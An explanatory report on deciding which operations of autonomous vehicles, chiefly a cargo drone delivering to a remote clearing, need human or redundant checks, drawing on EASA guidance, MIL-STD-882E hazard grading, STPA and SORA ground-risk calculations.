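# Which operations of self-directed vehicles can run without human or redundant checks

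## The vehicles, the checks and what missing infrastructure takes away

A self-directed vehicle travels under the control of its own software, with no driver, pilot or crew on board to correct it. Airport shuttles and some metro lines have worked this way for decades, on fenced tracks where signals, platforms and control-room staff handle most of what could go wrong. Operators now send such vehicles to places without roads, signals, reliable maps or staff. For each step of a trip, meaning a single operation such as choosing a landing spot or releasing cargo, operators have to determine whether a person or a second, independent system could catch a mistake in time. If neither could, the step is unchecked, and the automated system performing it has to be good enough on its own.

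Cargo drones are small uncrewed aircraft with wings, rotors or both, and uncrewed helicopters carry heavier loads to sites with no runway. Off-road trucks haul ore, timber or military supplies over ground without lanes or kerbs. Landers set down equipment on the Moon and Mars, and rovers drive across the surface. A radio signal takes little more than a second to reach the Moon but several minutes to reach Mars, so a Mars lander has usually touched down before engineers on Earth learn that its descent has begun. There are still few fully crewless or remotely operated ships, though trials are multiplying, according to *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), an announcement by the IMO, the UN's shipping agency.

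Advanced electronics alone do not put a vehicle in this group. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted a safety code for maritime autonomous surface ships, the MASS Code. Shipping Australia, a trade body, interprets the code as being less about the technology than about how people run the ship: where it is controlled from, what role remains on board, and which tasks a remote centre and software handle. The same applies to aircraft and trucks. A helicopter with an excellent autopilot still has a human check if it also has a pilot.

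### A cargo drone and a clearing

A cargo drone with a span of 3 m might carry supplies to a clearing 72 km from its base. At an airspeed of 20 m/s, the flight takes an hour each way in still air. Against a steady headwind of 5 m/s, the outbound leg takes 80 minutes.

The base has staff, a prepared pad and mobile coverage. The clearing is unsurveyed and has no mobile coverage, and the people waiting there for the cargo have no training with aircraft. The other assumptions are that the land under the route is thinly populated, that satellite positioning works unless blocked or jammed, and that the drone carries enough energy for both legs and a reserve, since the clearing has no charger. A remote supervisor, a person at the base who oversees the flight over a data link, needs a satellite or radio relay once the drone leaves mobile coverage. That link can drop out, which operators call lost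 link.

### What a person can check, and when

Before take-off, a person at the base can check the route, load, forecast and chosen clearing, then either approve the whole mission or keep the drone on the ground. This catches errors visible in the plan but not later changes, such as cattle wandering into the clearing forty minutes after take-off.

When a supervisor approves a single action, the check comes closer to the moment of danger. The drone hovers above the clearing, transmits a picture and descends only once the supervisor agrees. The link must carry both the picture and the answer, and the vehicle must be able to wait safely. A truck can stand still for an hour, but a hovering drone keeps draining its battery, and a lander in descent cannot wait at all.

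Under live supervision, the vehicle acts without waiting for approval while a person watches and can step in. The 2024 edition of the *Concept Paper* on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the example of a pilot who breaks off an approach even though the automatic system has decided to continue the landing. Such a check works only if the person can step in before harm is done. If a supervisor needs ten seconds to notice and correct a wrong turn, a drone flying at 20 m/s travels 200 m in that time, and any delay in the link adds to the distance. This hardly matters high over empty forest, but in the last few metres above the clearing the correction comes too late to prevent harm.

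People can also review the trip afterwards if the vehicle keeps records. EASA wants data recorded for continuous safety monitoring and accident investigation. At sea, the IMO's *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), written before the code was adopted, proposed automatically storing any fallback response and its time, on board and at the remote operations centre as appropriate. The copy ashore would survive if the vessel sank. Review protects later trips, but it cannot stop the error it finds, so a step with no other check still runs unchecked.

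Naming a person in a procedure therefore does little to show that the human check will work. EASA (2026), in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. For the drone, the abnormal case that matters is a lost link, because it removes both single-action approval and live supervision.

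### What a second system can check

Engineers can build the check into the vehicle instead. A redundant check is a second technical system, independent of the first, that can detect a wrong action and prevent the harm it would cause. How many wrong actions it catches depends on how much the two systems actually differ.

The simplest redundant check is a duplicate, such as a second identical altimeter or flight computer. A duplicate protects well against random hardware failures but much less against design mistakes. The aviation practice that EASA describes treats only hardware failures as random, and treats development errors as a possible common source of failure across several units. For example, if two computers run the same landing software on the same camera image and one picks a bad spot, the other will pick it too. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or flaw defeats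 two supposedly independent systems at once.

A second system of a different design does the same job by another method. If a camera-based program classifies the clearing as level, a laser rangefinder can measure the slope, and a flaw in the image software will not affect the laser's measurement. Some problems can still affect both systems, such as fog, which degrades cameras and lasers, or a failed power supply, which shuts down everything connected to it.

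A monitor with a backup, a design engineers call run-time assurance, checks only whether the vehicle is about to break a limit, such as the edge of its permitted route or a maximum rate of descent. If it is, the monitor hands control to a simpler function that turns the drone around or brings it down gently. The monitor does not have to work out the right action, but it misses wrong choices that break no limit, such as a smooth landing in the wrong clearing.

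Checks of this kind change how much an operator has to prove about the first system. For software tools in aviation organisations, EASA proposes that a tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such verification, the tool should meet a standard in line with the risk. The proposal covers tools rather than flight controls, but the same reasoning applies to a step in a mission, where an operator who removes a check needs more evidence for the systems that remain.

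### What the place itself used to check

Supporting infrastructure is whatever a place provides to a vehicle from outside. Each item checks the vehicle's work, lets someone else check it, or limits the damage when the checks fail, though much of it looks like mere convenience.

| Infrastructure | What it checks | What the drone has at the clearing |
|---|---|---|
| Positioning signals | Whether the vehicle is where its own motion sensors place it | Satellite signals, if nothing blocks or jams them |
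| Mobile network or other data link | Nothing by itself; it carries the live human checks | A satellite or relay link that can drop out |
| Maps and obstacle surveys | Whether the sensor picture agrees with what surveyors recorded | A coarse or outdated map |
| Surveyed runway, pad or graded road | Whether the surface is firm, level and clear | Ground that nobody has measured |
| Traffic control and position broadcasts | Separation from other vehicles | Whatever its own sensors detect |
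| Weather stations | Whether the forecast holds at the destination | A regional forecast |
| Trained ground staff | Whether the area, the load and the vehicle are fit for the next step | Untrained recipients |
| Rescue and repair | Damage and wear, after the event | No prompt help |

Runways are the clearest example of what is lost when infrastructure is missing. Before an aircraft arrives, surveyors have measured the runway's slope, engineers have tested the strength of its surface, and staff keep it clear of obstacles. Landing software that aims for the runway relies on all that work. Comparable software landing in a clearing has to both find a landing surface and judge whether it is safe, and no one has inspected the ground beforehand for hazards such as a ditch hidden by tall grass.

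Separation from other aircraft works in a similar way. A controller who can see two aircraft on a display can turn one of them away even if neither crew has noticed the other, but many crewed aircraft are not visible in this way. The Mobility Alliance's *White Paper BVLOS UAS Operations* (2025), an industry paper on drone flights beyond the pilot's line of sight, lists the lack of "electronic conspicuity" in crewed aviation among the obstacles to such flights, meaning that some aircraft carry nothing that makes them electronically visible to others. So even in organised airspace, the outside check on separation can miss some aircraft, possibly including a light aircraft flying low over the forest.

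Ships keep one outside check almost anywhere, because a worldwide tracking system regularly reports their identity and position to governments. A coastal authority can therefore, in principle, notice a crewless ship that has left its route. IMO reports that its safety committee has approved amendments to give coastal states the standard reports free of charge, and a decision on adopting them is due in December 2026. Without authentication, authorities can check only what the sender chose to transmit. The committee has also brought in a newer radio system that adds authentication to reduce the risk of spoofing, or forged signals.

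Remote places tend to lack several of these items at once. The valley with no mobile mast probably also has no weather station and no road that a repair crew could use. Removing the human supervisor from a flight to the clearing takes away one of the few remaining checks, so it is a much bigger change than doing the same at an airport.

Remoteness also has a large advantage, because fewer people are there to be hurt. A rover that tips over on Mars injures nobody, and if the drone falls halfway along its route, it most likely hits trees. The danger is greatest at the two ends of the route, especially at the clearing, where untrained people stand close to a machine that has just flown for an hour uninspected.

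However, a fault in a remote place is more likely to run its full course. Halfway out, the drone is 36 km from either end of the route, which is nine hours on foot at 4 km/h even on easy ground. With nobody near enough to put it out, a battery fire there burns out or spreads. A crewless ship has nobody aboard to fight a fire or stop a leak. According to IMO, the MASS Code introduces new requirements in areas that include fire safety and search and rescue. An empty landscape is therefore a reason to relax some checks on what the drone might hit, but not those on whether it can cope with its own faults.

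### Where the system should work, and where it stops

Every claim that a vehicle can act alone depends on its operating domain, the stated conditions of terrain, weather, traffic, speed and communication links in which the system should work. EASA wants developers to define this domain for the whole system and in finer detail for the machine-learning part. The limits may depend on each other. For example, the maximum wind speed permitted for a drone could fall as its load rises. EASA's guidance also includes operating scenarios in which the system performs worse than expected, as well as normal operation.

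These domains are hard to define. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a tabular language for defining them because developers have no further guidance on how to do so. Even when a domain is well defined, missing infrastructure makes it harder to tell whether the drone is inside it. The domain may include a maximum ground slope, but nobody has measured the slope of the clearing. The drone has to check for itself, with the same sensors that it will use to land.

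A vehicle that cannot continue needs a safe stop, a state in which it can remain at acceptable risk. Road standards call this a minimal risk condition, and the contents list of the IMO's *MASS Code* uses "fallback state" for ships. A UN forum approved the first global regulations on fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a tracker of vehicle rules, lists a May 2026 draft that replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The newer phrase is more accurate for remote vehicles because it means only that the risk has been reduced. A truck can brake and stand, and a ship can hold its position, anchor or drift, depending on depth and weather. The drone cannot stop in the air for long, and a safe stop mid-route means landing on ground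 even less familiar than the clearing.

### How much the human still does

In aviation, EASA already sorts AI-based systems into four levels by the human share of the work. It describes them as follows, in shortened form.

| Level | What the AI does | What the human still does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Makes all decisions, without direct contact with the AI |
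| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | Makes every decision |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically, in cooperation with a person | Oversees the work and can override it |
| 3 | Runs operations automatically | Intervenes rarely in real time, or not at all |

The 2024 *Concept Paper* began at Level 1, and its sublevels progressively reduce human oversight. At Level 2A, the person can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. At 2B, the system takes some decisions relatively independently, but the person can still intervene in every action. At 3A, the person may override only selected decisions and actions, when safety or security requires it, and after an alert. At 3B, no person takes part. The move to 3A weakens the human check more than the wording suggests, because a supervisor who waits for alerts catches only failures that trigger one. If the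 drone's software mistakes a pond for level ground and registers nothing unusual, the supervisor gets no alert.

Guidance for Level 3 is still in draft. In June, EASA (2026) released for comment a new edition of the *Concept Paper* that covers operations in which the human is remote or absent. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a private blog post on the draft's opening chapters, describes an option called delegated oversight, in which an independent technical system replaces the person watching. If that reading is right, EASA is willing to consider a redundant check in place of a human one.

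The scale is of limited use for classifying single steps. It covers only systems that contain AI, so it leaves out a conventional autopilot with no person in charge. EASA also assigns a whole system one fixed level, the highest it reaches, and advises against splitting the system into small functions to classify it. While the link holds and the supervisor reacts to alerts, the cargo drone's flight matches EASA's example of Level 3A, in which an operator with a fleet of drones ends one drone's flight after an alert. Once the link drops, nobody can override the drone, which fits the description of Level 3B. A drone built to finish its landing without a link would presumably count as 3B for the entire trip, including the fifty-odd minutes when someone at the base was watching. EASA's 2024 text left the exact boundary between 3A and 3B to the Level 3 guidance.

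## Listing the steps of a mission and grading what each can do wrong

EASA assigns one level to a whole system. An operator deciding where to place checks needs to grade each operation separately, because some operations in the cargo drone's trip could kill someone within seconds, while others could at worst waste a few hours.

A workable rule is to start a new step wherever there is a change in what could still stop an error. "Land at the clearing" is too coarse to be one step because it covers choosing a spot, descending to it and stopping the rotors. A drone can abandon a badly chosen spot by flying home, but it can't do that from half a metre above the ground. "Speed up the left front motor" is too fine, since nobody could usefully check it on its own.

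### What a functional hazard assessment does

In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list everything a system does and ask what would happen if it did each thing wrongly. They start with functions, such as releasing the cargo, rather than parts, such as the latch, so they can begin before anyone has chosen the parts. The US military calls its version a functional hazard analysis. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide for American defence programmes from the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities, divides the work into nine tasks.

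Analysts first split the system into its parts or main functions and list everything it can do. They compare the functions in the specification with those they believe the system has, then search the hardware literature for any that both lists missed. Off-the-shelf components are especially likely to contain hidden functions. For example, a purchased autopilot might have a factory setting that returns the drone to its last take-off point after a fault. If the fault happened on the way home, the drone would fly back to the clearing, where the recipients may still be unpacking.

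Each function can then fail in four ways. For releasing the cargo, they look like this:

- **It does not happen.** The latch stays shut, and the recipients tug at the load underneath a machine that may start again.
- **It happens badly.** One of two straps lets go, and the drone lifts off with the load hanging from the other.
- **It happens out of sequence.** The latch opens before the rotors stop, and people reach in.
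- **It happens at the wrong time.** The latch opens in flight. From a height of 100 m, the load reaches the ground in about 4.5 seconds, ignoring air resistance.

Analysts record the consequence and severity of each failure and rate the function by its most severe one. They trace every dangerous function to the software that carries it out, decide how thoroughly developers must verify that software, and write requirements to contain the failure. For the drone, they might require a switch in the landing gear that cuts power to the latch in flight.

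The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities treat this tracing into software as a main purpose of the military version. They describe the civil version, in the aviation standard ARP 4761, as primarily a way to find hazards, but see no reason why one worksheet could not serve both purposes. Either way, analysts have to update the worksheet whenever the design changes.

### What STPA adds

Some accidents happen even though every part works as designed. According to the US military's *Software System Safety Engineering Handbook*, traditional functional hazard techniques miss hazards that arise when engineers connect separate systems. Its example is a weapon control system that relies on a command system and cannot check whether the orders it receives are valid.

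Analysts look for such cases with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They name the losses they want to prevent, then draw the system as a set of controllers, human and automatic, that send commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. They then look for reasons why a controller might make these errors, such as late feedback.

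Suppose the supervisor sees a dog run into the clearing and tells the drone to climb. The link delays the command by four seconds. In that time the drone touches down and people step forward, so when the command arrives, it speeds up the rotors beside them. This happens even though the supervisor acted sensibly and the drone obeyed. A functional assessment covers late actions, but an analyst using it might ask only whether a late climb would save the dog, and forget that people have moved.

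The two methods overlap a lot, and a small operator may not have time to apply both to everything. STPA is most useful for commands that cross the data link and for steps where the drone and the recipients respond to each other.

### Five questions for each step

Once the hazards are on paper, five questions grade each step.

**How bad is the worst credible outcome?** The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the US military standard known as MIL-STD-882E, has four severity classes. Leaving aside environmental damage, which it also counts, they are:

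| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Under $100,000 |

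Losing a $60,000 drone is therefore negligible if it falls in an empty forest but catastrophic if it hits a walker. Someone walking under the route is unlikely but credible, so the operator still grades the fall as catastrophic. The operator accounts for the sparse population later, when working out how often the drone may fail.

Grading a step includes asking whether its outcome can be undone. The drone can abandon a bad landing spot at any time before it descends, but nobody can reverse a drop once the load is falling.

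**The time between an error and harm** varies widely within one flight. A drone flying at 20 m/s with a heading error of 5 degrees drifts sideways at about 1.7 m/s, so it takes nearly two minutes to stray 200 m from its route. If a light aircraft approaches it head-on at 50 m/s, the two close at 70 m/s and cover a 2 km gap in 29 seconds. When the drone descends at 1 m/s, the last 3 m take three seconds.

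**Can the vehicle itself detect the error?** The drone can detect unexpectedly high energy use from its own measurements, but those measurements don't show that the landing software has classified a pond as level ground.

**Is a safe stop available at that moment?** Before take-off, the drone can stay on the pad. Above the clearing, it can fly home with its cargo if it has enough energy. Halfway along the route, it has no safe place to stop because there is only forest below.

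If the worst outcome is slight, the step can usually run unchecked. If the outcome is severe but the vehicle can wait safely, a person has a chance to check the step. If the harm comes too quickly for a person, or the link may be down, the step needs a second system.

When no check fits a step, the operator has to change the step itself. The Department of Defense ranks removing a hazard by design above every other measure and puts warnings, procedures and training last. For catastrophic and critical hazards, it advises against relying on signs, procedures, training or protective equipment alone. Telling the recipients to stand back is therefore a weak defence against a spinning rotor.

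### Who or what can still intervene

MIL-STD-882E also grades software by how much room it leaves for intervention, because engineers can't estimate a new software function's failure probability from past data the way they do for hardware. Slides from the NDIA, a US defence industry association, quote a rule from a joint military handbook: engineers should assume in their fault calculations that the software fails every time, unless analysis supports a lower probability.

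The standard has five software control categories. The drone examples in the table are illustrations.

| Category | What the software does | What stands between an error and harm | Example on the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware that could cause harm | Nothing that can reliably detect the error and intervene in time | One program lands the drone alone |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | Enough time for an independent safety mechanism, or for the operator's planned response | A separate laser monitor can break off the landing |
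| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that another controller must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions | Redundant, independent mechanisms for each hazardous condition | The supervisor must release the descent, and separate slope and obstacle monitors can each block it |
| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions | Avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator's response | A display of wind trends for planning later flights |
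| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls safety-significant hardware nor supplies safety-significant information | No barrier is necessary | A photograph for the delivery record |

Categories 1 to 3 matter most for deciding on checks. In Category 1, a single software error can lead directly to harm. Category 2 leaves time for independent intervention, while in Category 3 several defences have to fail before anyone gets hurt. A supervisor's approval is not enough to put a step in Category 3, which also requires redundant mechanisms. The categories also depend partly on complexity, since the notes to Category 1 include time-critical software with many interacting parts and those to Category 2 describe moderately complex software.

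Category and severity together give a criticality index, which sets the minimum verification work.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing further. A lower index means more work, but does not by itself make the design unacceptable. If a programme leaves index 1 work unfinished, it must record a high risk. Its manager then either pays for the missing work or prepares a formal case for accepting the risk.

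In the catastrophic column, adding one independent mechanism, such as a monitor, to the landing program moves it from Category 1 to Category 2. This makes the landing safer, but the index stays at 1, so the developers still have to analyse the code. The index changes to 2 only when the program reaches Category 3.

This is a problem for software that learns from examples. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, analyze a fictional US Navy system in which two walking robots deliver hazardous packages. An image-recognition network identifies the recipient, and delivery to the wrong person counts as catastrophic. They argue that the index 1 tasks could probably never be completed for such a network, because existing methods of code analysis do not work on trained models and testing every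 possible input takes too long. They advise first asking whether the function needs machine learning, then aiming for Category 3 by adding people or conventional systems as checks.

Category 3 solves only part of the problem, since index 2 still requires an analysis of architecture and design. The paper lists as an open question what such an analysis means when even the developer has a limited understanding of the network. In 2021, the paper reported that no guidance existed for analysing the safety of these functions, but a 2024 NDIA presentation describes a defence course based partly on guidance for machine learning and verification rigour.

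The standard may also change. The categories above follow the 2012 text, which the department amended in September 2023. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and listed a new edition as one possible outcome.

### The cargo drone's fourteen steps

The table below applies the five questions to the drone, assuming that it costs less than $100,000 and carries ordinary supplies, and that base staff keep the pad and its surroundings empty during take-off and landing. The flight home repeats steps 4 to 7, so they appear only once. The grades are judgements for a worked example, and an operator with different equipment might grade the steps differently.

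| Step | Worst credible outcome | Can it be undone? | Time from error to harm | Can the drone detect it? | Safe stop? | Provisional verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Secure the load | Catastrophic: load falls on someone | Until take-off | Minutes to an hour | Partly: it can weigh the load but not see a frayed strap | Yes, on the pad | Human check |
| 2. Enter the route and flight limits | Catastrophic: drone flies into people or high ground | Until take-off, then only over the link | Minutes to an hour | Partly: it can reject a damaged file but not a wrong destination | Yes, on the pad | Human check |
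| 3. Take off from the base | Negligible: drone breaks on an empty pad | No | 1–3 seconds | Mostly, from tilt and thrust | Only in the first metre | Unchecked |
| 4. Stay on the route and above the terrain | Catastrophic: crash onto a person | Until impact | Seconds to minutes | Only if its position is right | No | Redundant check |
| 5. Choose a cruise speed for the wind | Negligible: wasted trip | Yes | Tens of minutes | Yes, from energy use | No, but the harm is slight | Unchecked |
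| 6. Keep clear of other aircraft | Catastrophic: mid-air collision | Until impact | About 30 seconds | No, if it has missed the aircraft | No | Redundant check |
| 7. Turn back if energy or weather falls short | Catastrophic: crash onto a person | Until home is out of range | Minutes to an hour | Partly: a wrong battery reading hides the problem | Poor: unknown ground | Redundant check |
| 8. Choose a landing spot | Catastrophic: drone tips over beside people | Until descent | About a minute, including a hover | No, if bad ground looks level | Yes: fly home with the load | Human check |
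| 9. Descend and touch down | Catastrophic: drone strikes someone | Until the last few metres | 3 seconds at the end | Partly: tall grass hides hazards | Climb away, until the last few metres | Redundant check |
| 10. Stop the rotors | Catastrophic: blade strikes a recipient | No | Seconds | Yes, from rotor speed | Yes, once power is off | Redundant check |
| 11. Release the cargo | Catastrophic: load falls in flight | No | 4.5 seconds from 100 m | Partly, from latch position | On the ground only | Redundant check |
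| 12. Restart the rotors | Catastrophic: blade strikes a recipient | No | Under a second | No, if someone is in a blind spot | Yes: stay on the ground | Human check |
| 13. Lift off from the clearing | Catastrophic: drone falls on someone | Only in the first metre | 1–3 seconds | Partly: a load sensor can reveal a snagged strap | Only in the first metre | Redundant check |
| 14. Land at the base | Negligible: drone breaks on an empty pad | Until the last few metres | 3 seconds at the end | Mostly, against a surveyed pad | Yes: climb away and retry | Unchecked |

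Steps 9 and 14 are the same landing manoeuvre but have different grades. The base staff keep the pad empty, which reduces the worst outcome from a death to a broken drone. They do not check the landing itself and could not stop it in its last three seconds. For Category 1 software, the lower severity changes the criticality index from 1 to 4. If the same program performs both landings, however, it must still meet index 1, because a function is graded by its most severe outcome.

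Step 5 can run unchecked only because step 7 has a check. A badly chosen speed drains the battery, but as long as a separate energy monitor turns the drone around in time, the worst result is a failed delivery. If the operator removes that monitor, step 5 needs a new grade.

Human checks work best at steps where the drone can wait. At step 12, it can sit on the ground with its rotors off until the supervisor has checked its surroundings through its cameras, and a delay does little harm. At step 8, it has less time to wait, but it can still carry the load home if the supervisor doesn't answer.

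Different cargo would change the table. If the packages were hazardous, like those in the Navy example, handing one to the wrong person would become catastrophic, and the operator would have to add a step for identifying the recipient. A switch that prevents the latch from opening in flight would not prevent that mistake.

### Grading the mission as a whole

A single grade for the whole trip, in place of the table, would mostly hide the risk of the final descent. At 1 m/s, the last 30 m take half a minute, less than 1% of an hour-long leg. An average over the flight would mostly reflect the quiet cruise above trees and barely reflect the half minute when the aircraft is closest to people.

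Giving the whole trip the grade of its worst step causes the opposite problem. A supervisor then has to watch everything, including the choice of cruise speed, and if the link is lost, the vehicle can't carry out even the steps that never needed a person. The long cruise also uses up the supervisor's attention, leaving none for the landing spot.

EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) contains SORA, a risk assessment that gives a drone operation a single assurance level from I to VI. Operators may have to repeat some of its steps if a flight passes through different environments, such as controlled and uncontrolled airspace. The level is useful for setting how strictly the operator must meet a list of safety objectives, but it does not show whether the landing spot or the rotor restart needs a person.

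SORA's safety targets also cover only people not involved in the operation. For those who agree to take part, EASA expects informed consent and suitable precautions, such as procedures. If the recipients count as participants, the assurance level reflects little of the danger in steps 10 to 12, where they are the people most at risk.

### Counting a person who has no time to act

A supervisor is a check only if this holds:

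time from error to harm > time to notice and decide + link delay in both directions + time for the vehicle to respond

In the light aircraft example, if the supervisor needs ten seconds, the link takes one second each way, and the drone needs eight seconds to move clear, the check takes 20 seconds. It works if the aircraft appears on the supervisor's screen at 2 km, which leaves 29 seconds before the collision, but fails if the aircraft appears only at 1 km, which leaves 14. The last 3 m above the clearing leave a supervisor no time to act, so that landing is still in Category 1 if it has no other safeguard.

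MIL-STD-882E has an error in a note to Category 2, about displays that require an operator to act at once. It assumes that "the time available does not exceed the time required" for an adequate response. Read literally, that leaves the operator with no time to spare, or too little. The category's main definition requires enough time for an independent mechanism to intervene, so the wording should almost certainly be the reverse. Anyone who copies the note into a safety case could justify relying on a supervisor who always reacts too late.

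The standard's optional guidance can mislead in a similar way. It rates a software defect by the number of independent barriers that remain before a catastrophic or critical accident. The risk is high with no barriers left, serious with one, medium with two and low with three, and a human action counts the same as a technical interlock. Adding a supervisor's name to the landing procedure could therefore lower the rating from high to serious without making the last three seconds any safer.

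For flights outside mobile coverage, an operator should work through the table once with the link up and once with it down. With the link down, nobody can approve the landing spot at step 8, so the drone has to take the cargo home. If the link fails after touchdown, the drone has to wait at step 12 with its rotors off, possibly for hours.

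## How reliable an unchecked step must be, and how many test hours show it

Eleven of the cargo drone's fourteen steps could kill someone, but a crash into empty forest rarely would. The acceptable failure rate therefore depends on how many people are underneath the drone. European regulators quantify this with SORA, a drone risk assessment developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. EASA adopted version 2.5 in September 2025 because operators and national authorities had found ambiguities and needless complexity in the old version, according to EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025).

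SORA starts from a target level of safety. For people on the ground who are not involved in the operation, the target is fewer than one death per million flight hours. For mid-air collisions, it is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours where pilots mainly watch out for each other, and fewer than one per billion where controllers keep aircraft apart. These targets should keep the risk to outsiders no higher than that from crewed aviation.

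Those deaths follow an event that SORA calls loss of control. EASA defines it as a situation that no contingency procedure can handle, or whose outcome depends heavily on luck. This includes a drone leaving its route and crashing because nobody can steer it back, but not a drone losing its link and flying home as planned. An unplanned emergency termination also counts, even if the drone comes down inside its permitted area.

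### The ground-risk formula

Four quantities determine the risk to people below:

expected deaths per hour = loss-of-control rate × people per square metre × area struck × chance of death

The second and third factors multiply to give the average number of people in the area that a crash sweeps. The chance of death turns this into deaths per crash, and the loss-of-control rate turns it into deaths per hour. Turned round, the formula gives the failure rate that an operator can tolerate:

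tolerable loss-of-control rate = target ÷ (people per square metre × area struck × chance of death)

Suppose the target is one death per million hours, and a crashing drone strikes 100 m² and kills anyone in that area. Over land with 5 people per square kilometre, crashes kill an average of one person per 2,000 crashes, so the drone can lose control twice in 1,000 hours and still meet the target. Over a suburb with 2,500 people per square kilometre, the average is one death per four crashes, so the tolerable rate drops to 4 in a million hours and the drone has to be 500 times more reliable.

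The 100 m² is a round, somewhat cautious figure. For a 3 m drone, EASA assumes 65 m², about the area of a strip 3.6 m wide and 18 m long. A 2023 draft guideline from EASA describes this "critical area" as the ground on which a person would be expected to die, so it already assumes near-certain death. The model also assumes a fixed-wing crash, which EASA says affects a larger area than other kinds. A multirotor that drops steeply would probably strike less ground. With 65 m², the tolerable rates rise to about 3 in 1,000 hours and 6 in a million hours.

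Over the forest, cost limits the acceptable loss rate more tightly than safety does. At two losses per 1,000 hours, an operator loses one drone every 250 two-hour missions. If the drone costs $60,000, that adds $240 to each delivery, and most operators would want a more reliable drone long before a regulator required one.

### How SORA turns the formula into classes

In practice, an operator reads the ground risk from a table. The class depends on the drone's size, its maximum speed and the number of people under it. These are the three smallest of the five size columns:

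| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None except participants | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The speed is the fastest the drone can be commanded to fly, whatever speed the operator plans for the trip. The cargo drone cruises at 20 m/s, but if its designer allows it to fly at 40 m/s, it belongs in the 8 m column.

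Operators have to use the highest population density anywhere in the area at risk, which includes a buffer on each side of the route. In principle, this buffer is at least as wide as the drone's maximum flying height. For flights up to 152 m high, EASA suggests population maps with squares of 200 m by 200 m. Read literally, this means that one house with four residents on a remote route gives its square a density of 100 people per square kilometre, which moves the cargo drone from class 3 to class 5. If the authority has no acceptable map, the operator may instead use a description of the area. EASA's description of "remote" land allows about one small building per square kilometre, so the drone could then stay in class 3 despite the house. Planning the route around the house is usually simplest.

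In *A Parametric Comparison of JARUS SORA 2.0 and 2.5 Ground Risk Models*, del Estal Herrero, Apter and Hristozov (2025) also call the grid poorly suited to very low flights. All three worked for drone companies, which would benefit from looser rules, but the lone-house calculation supports their criticism.

Operators can lower the class with mitigations, and each point lower represents roughly a tenfold cut in risk. A parachute that reduces the danger to people by 90% lowers the class by one point, and one that reduces it by 99% lowers the class by two but requires stricter evidence. Restricting flights to times when fewer people are outdoors can also lower the class.

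Air risk has its own four classes, from ARC-a to ARC-d. In ARC-a, crewed aircraft are so rare that the drone needs no means of avoiding them, and EASA gives parts of northern Sweden as an example. Meeting one is unlikely but possible in ARC-b, moderately likely in ARC-c, and a serious concern in ARC-d. The cargo drone flies low over forest where a light aircraft may occasionally pass, so ARC-b is a reasonable assumption.

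The two classes together give the specific assurance and integrity level, or SAIL:

| Air risk class | Final ground risk class 2 or lower | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 | Class 6 | Class 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| ARC-b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| ARC-c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| ARC-d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

Above ground risk class 7, the operation falls outside SORA and needs certification similar to that of larger aircraft. At class 7 or below, the SAIL determines how strictly the operator and designer must meet 17 safety objectives, such as maintenance, crew training and the quality of the data link.

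The cargo drone is rated SAIL II. del Estal Herrero and colleagues reach the same level for a 25 kg drone of similar size over fewer than 5 people per square kilometre. Under the old version, a fixed-wing drone flying that route beyond the pilot's sight was rated SAIL III. If the lone house counts, the cargo drone rises to SAIL IV, and EASA itself must verify the design. A route over 2,500 people per square kilometre leads to SAIL V and a full type certificate.

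### Hours without a failure

EASA says the SAIL is a level of confidence and is not quantitative. However, designers can support some of the safety objectives with flight tests, and the required hours imply a failure rate. To reach 95% confidence, a designer needs at least 30 hours without a loss of control for SAIL I, 300 for SAIL II and 3,000 for SAIL III. EASA considers this test method unfeasible from SAIL IV upwards.

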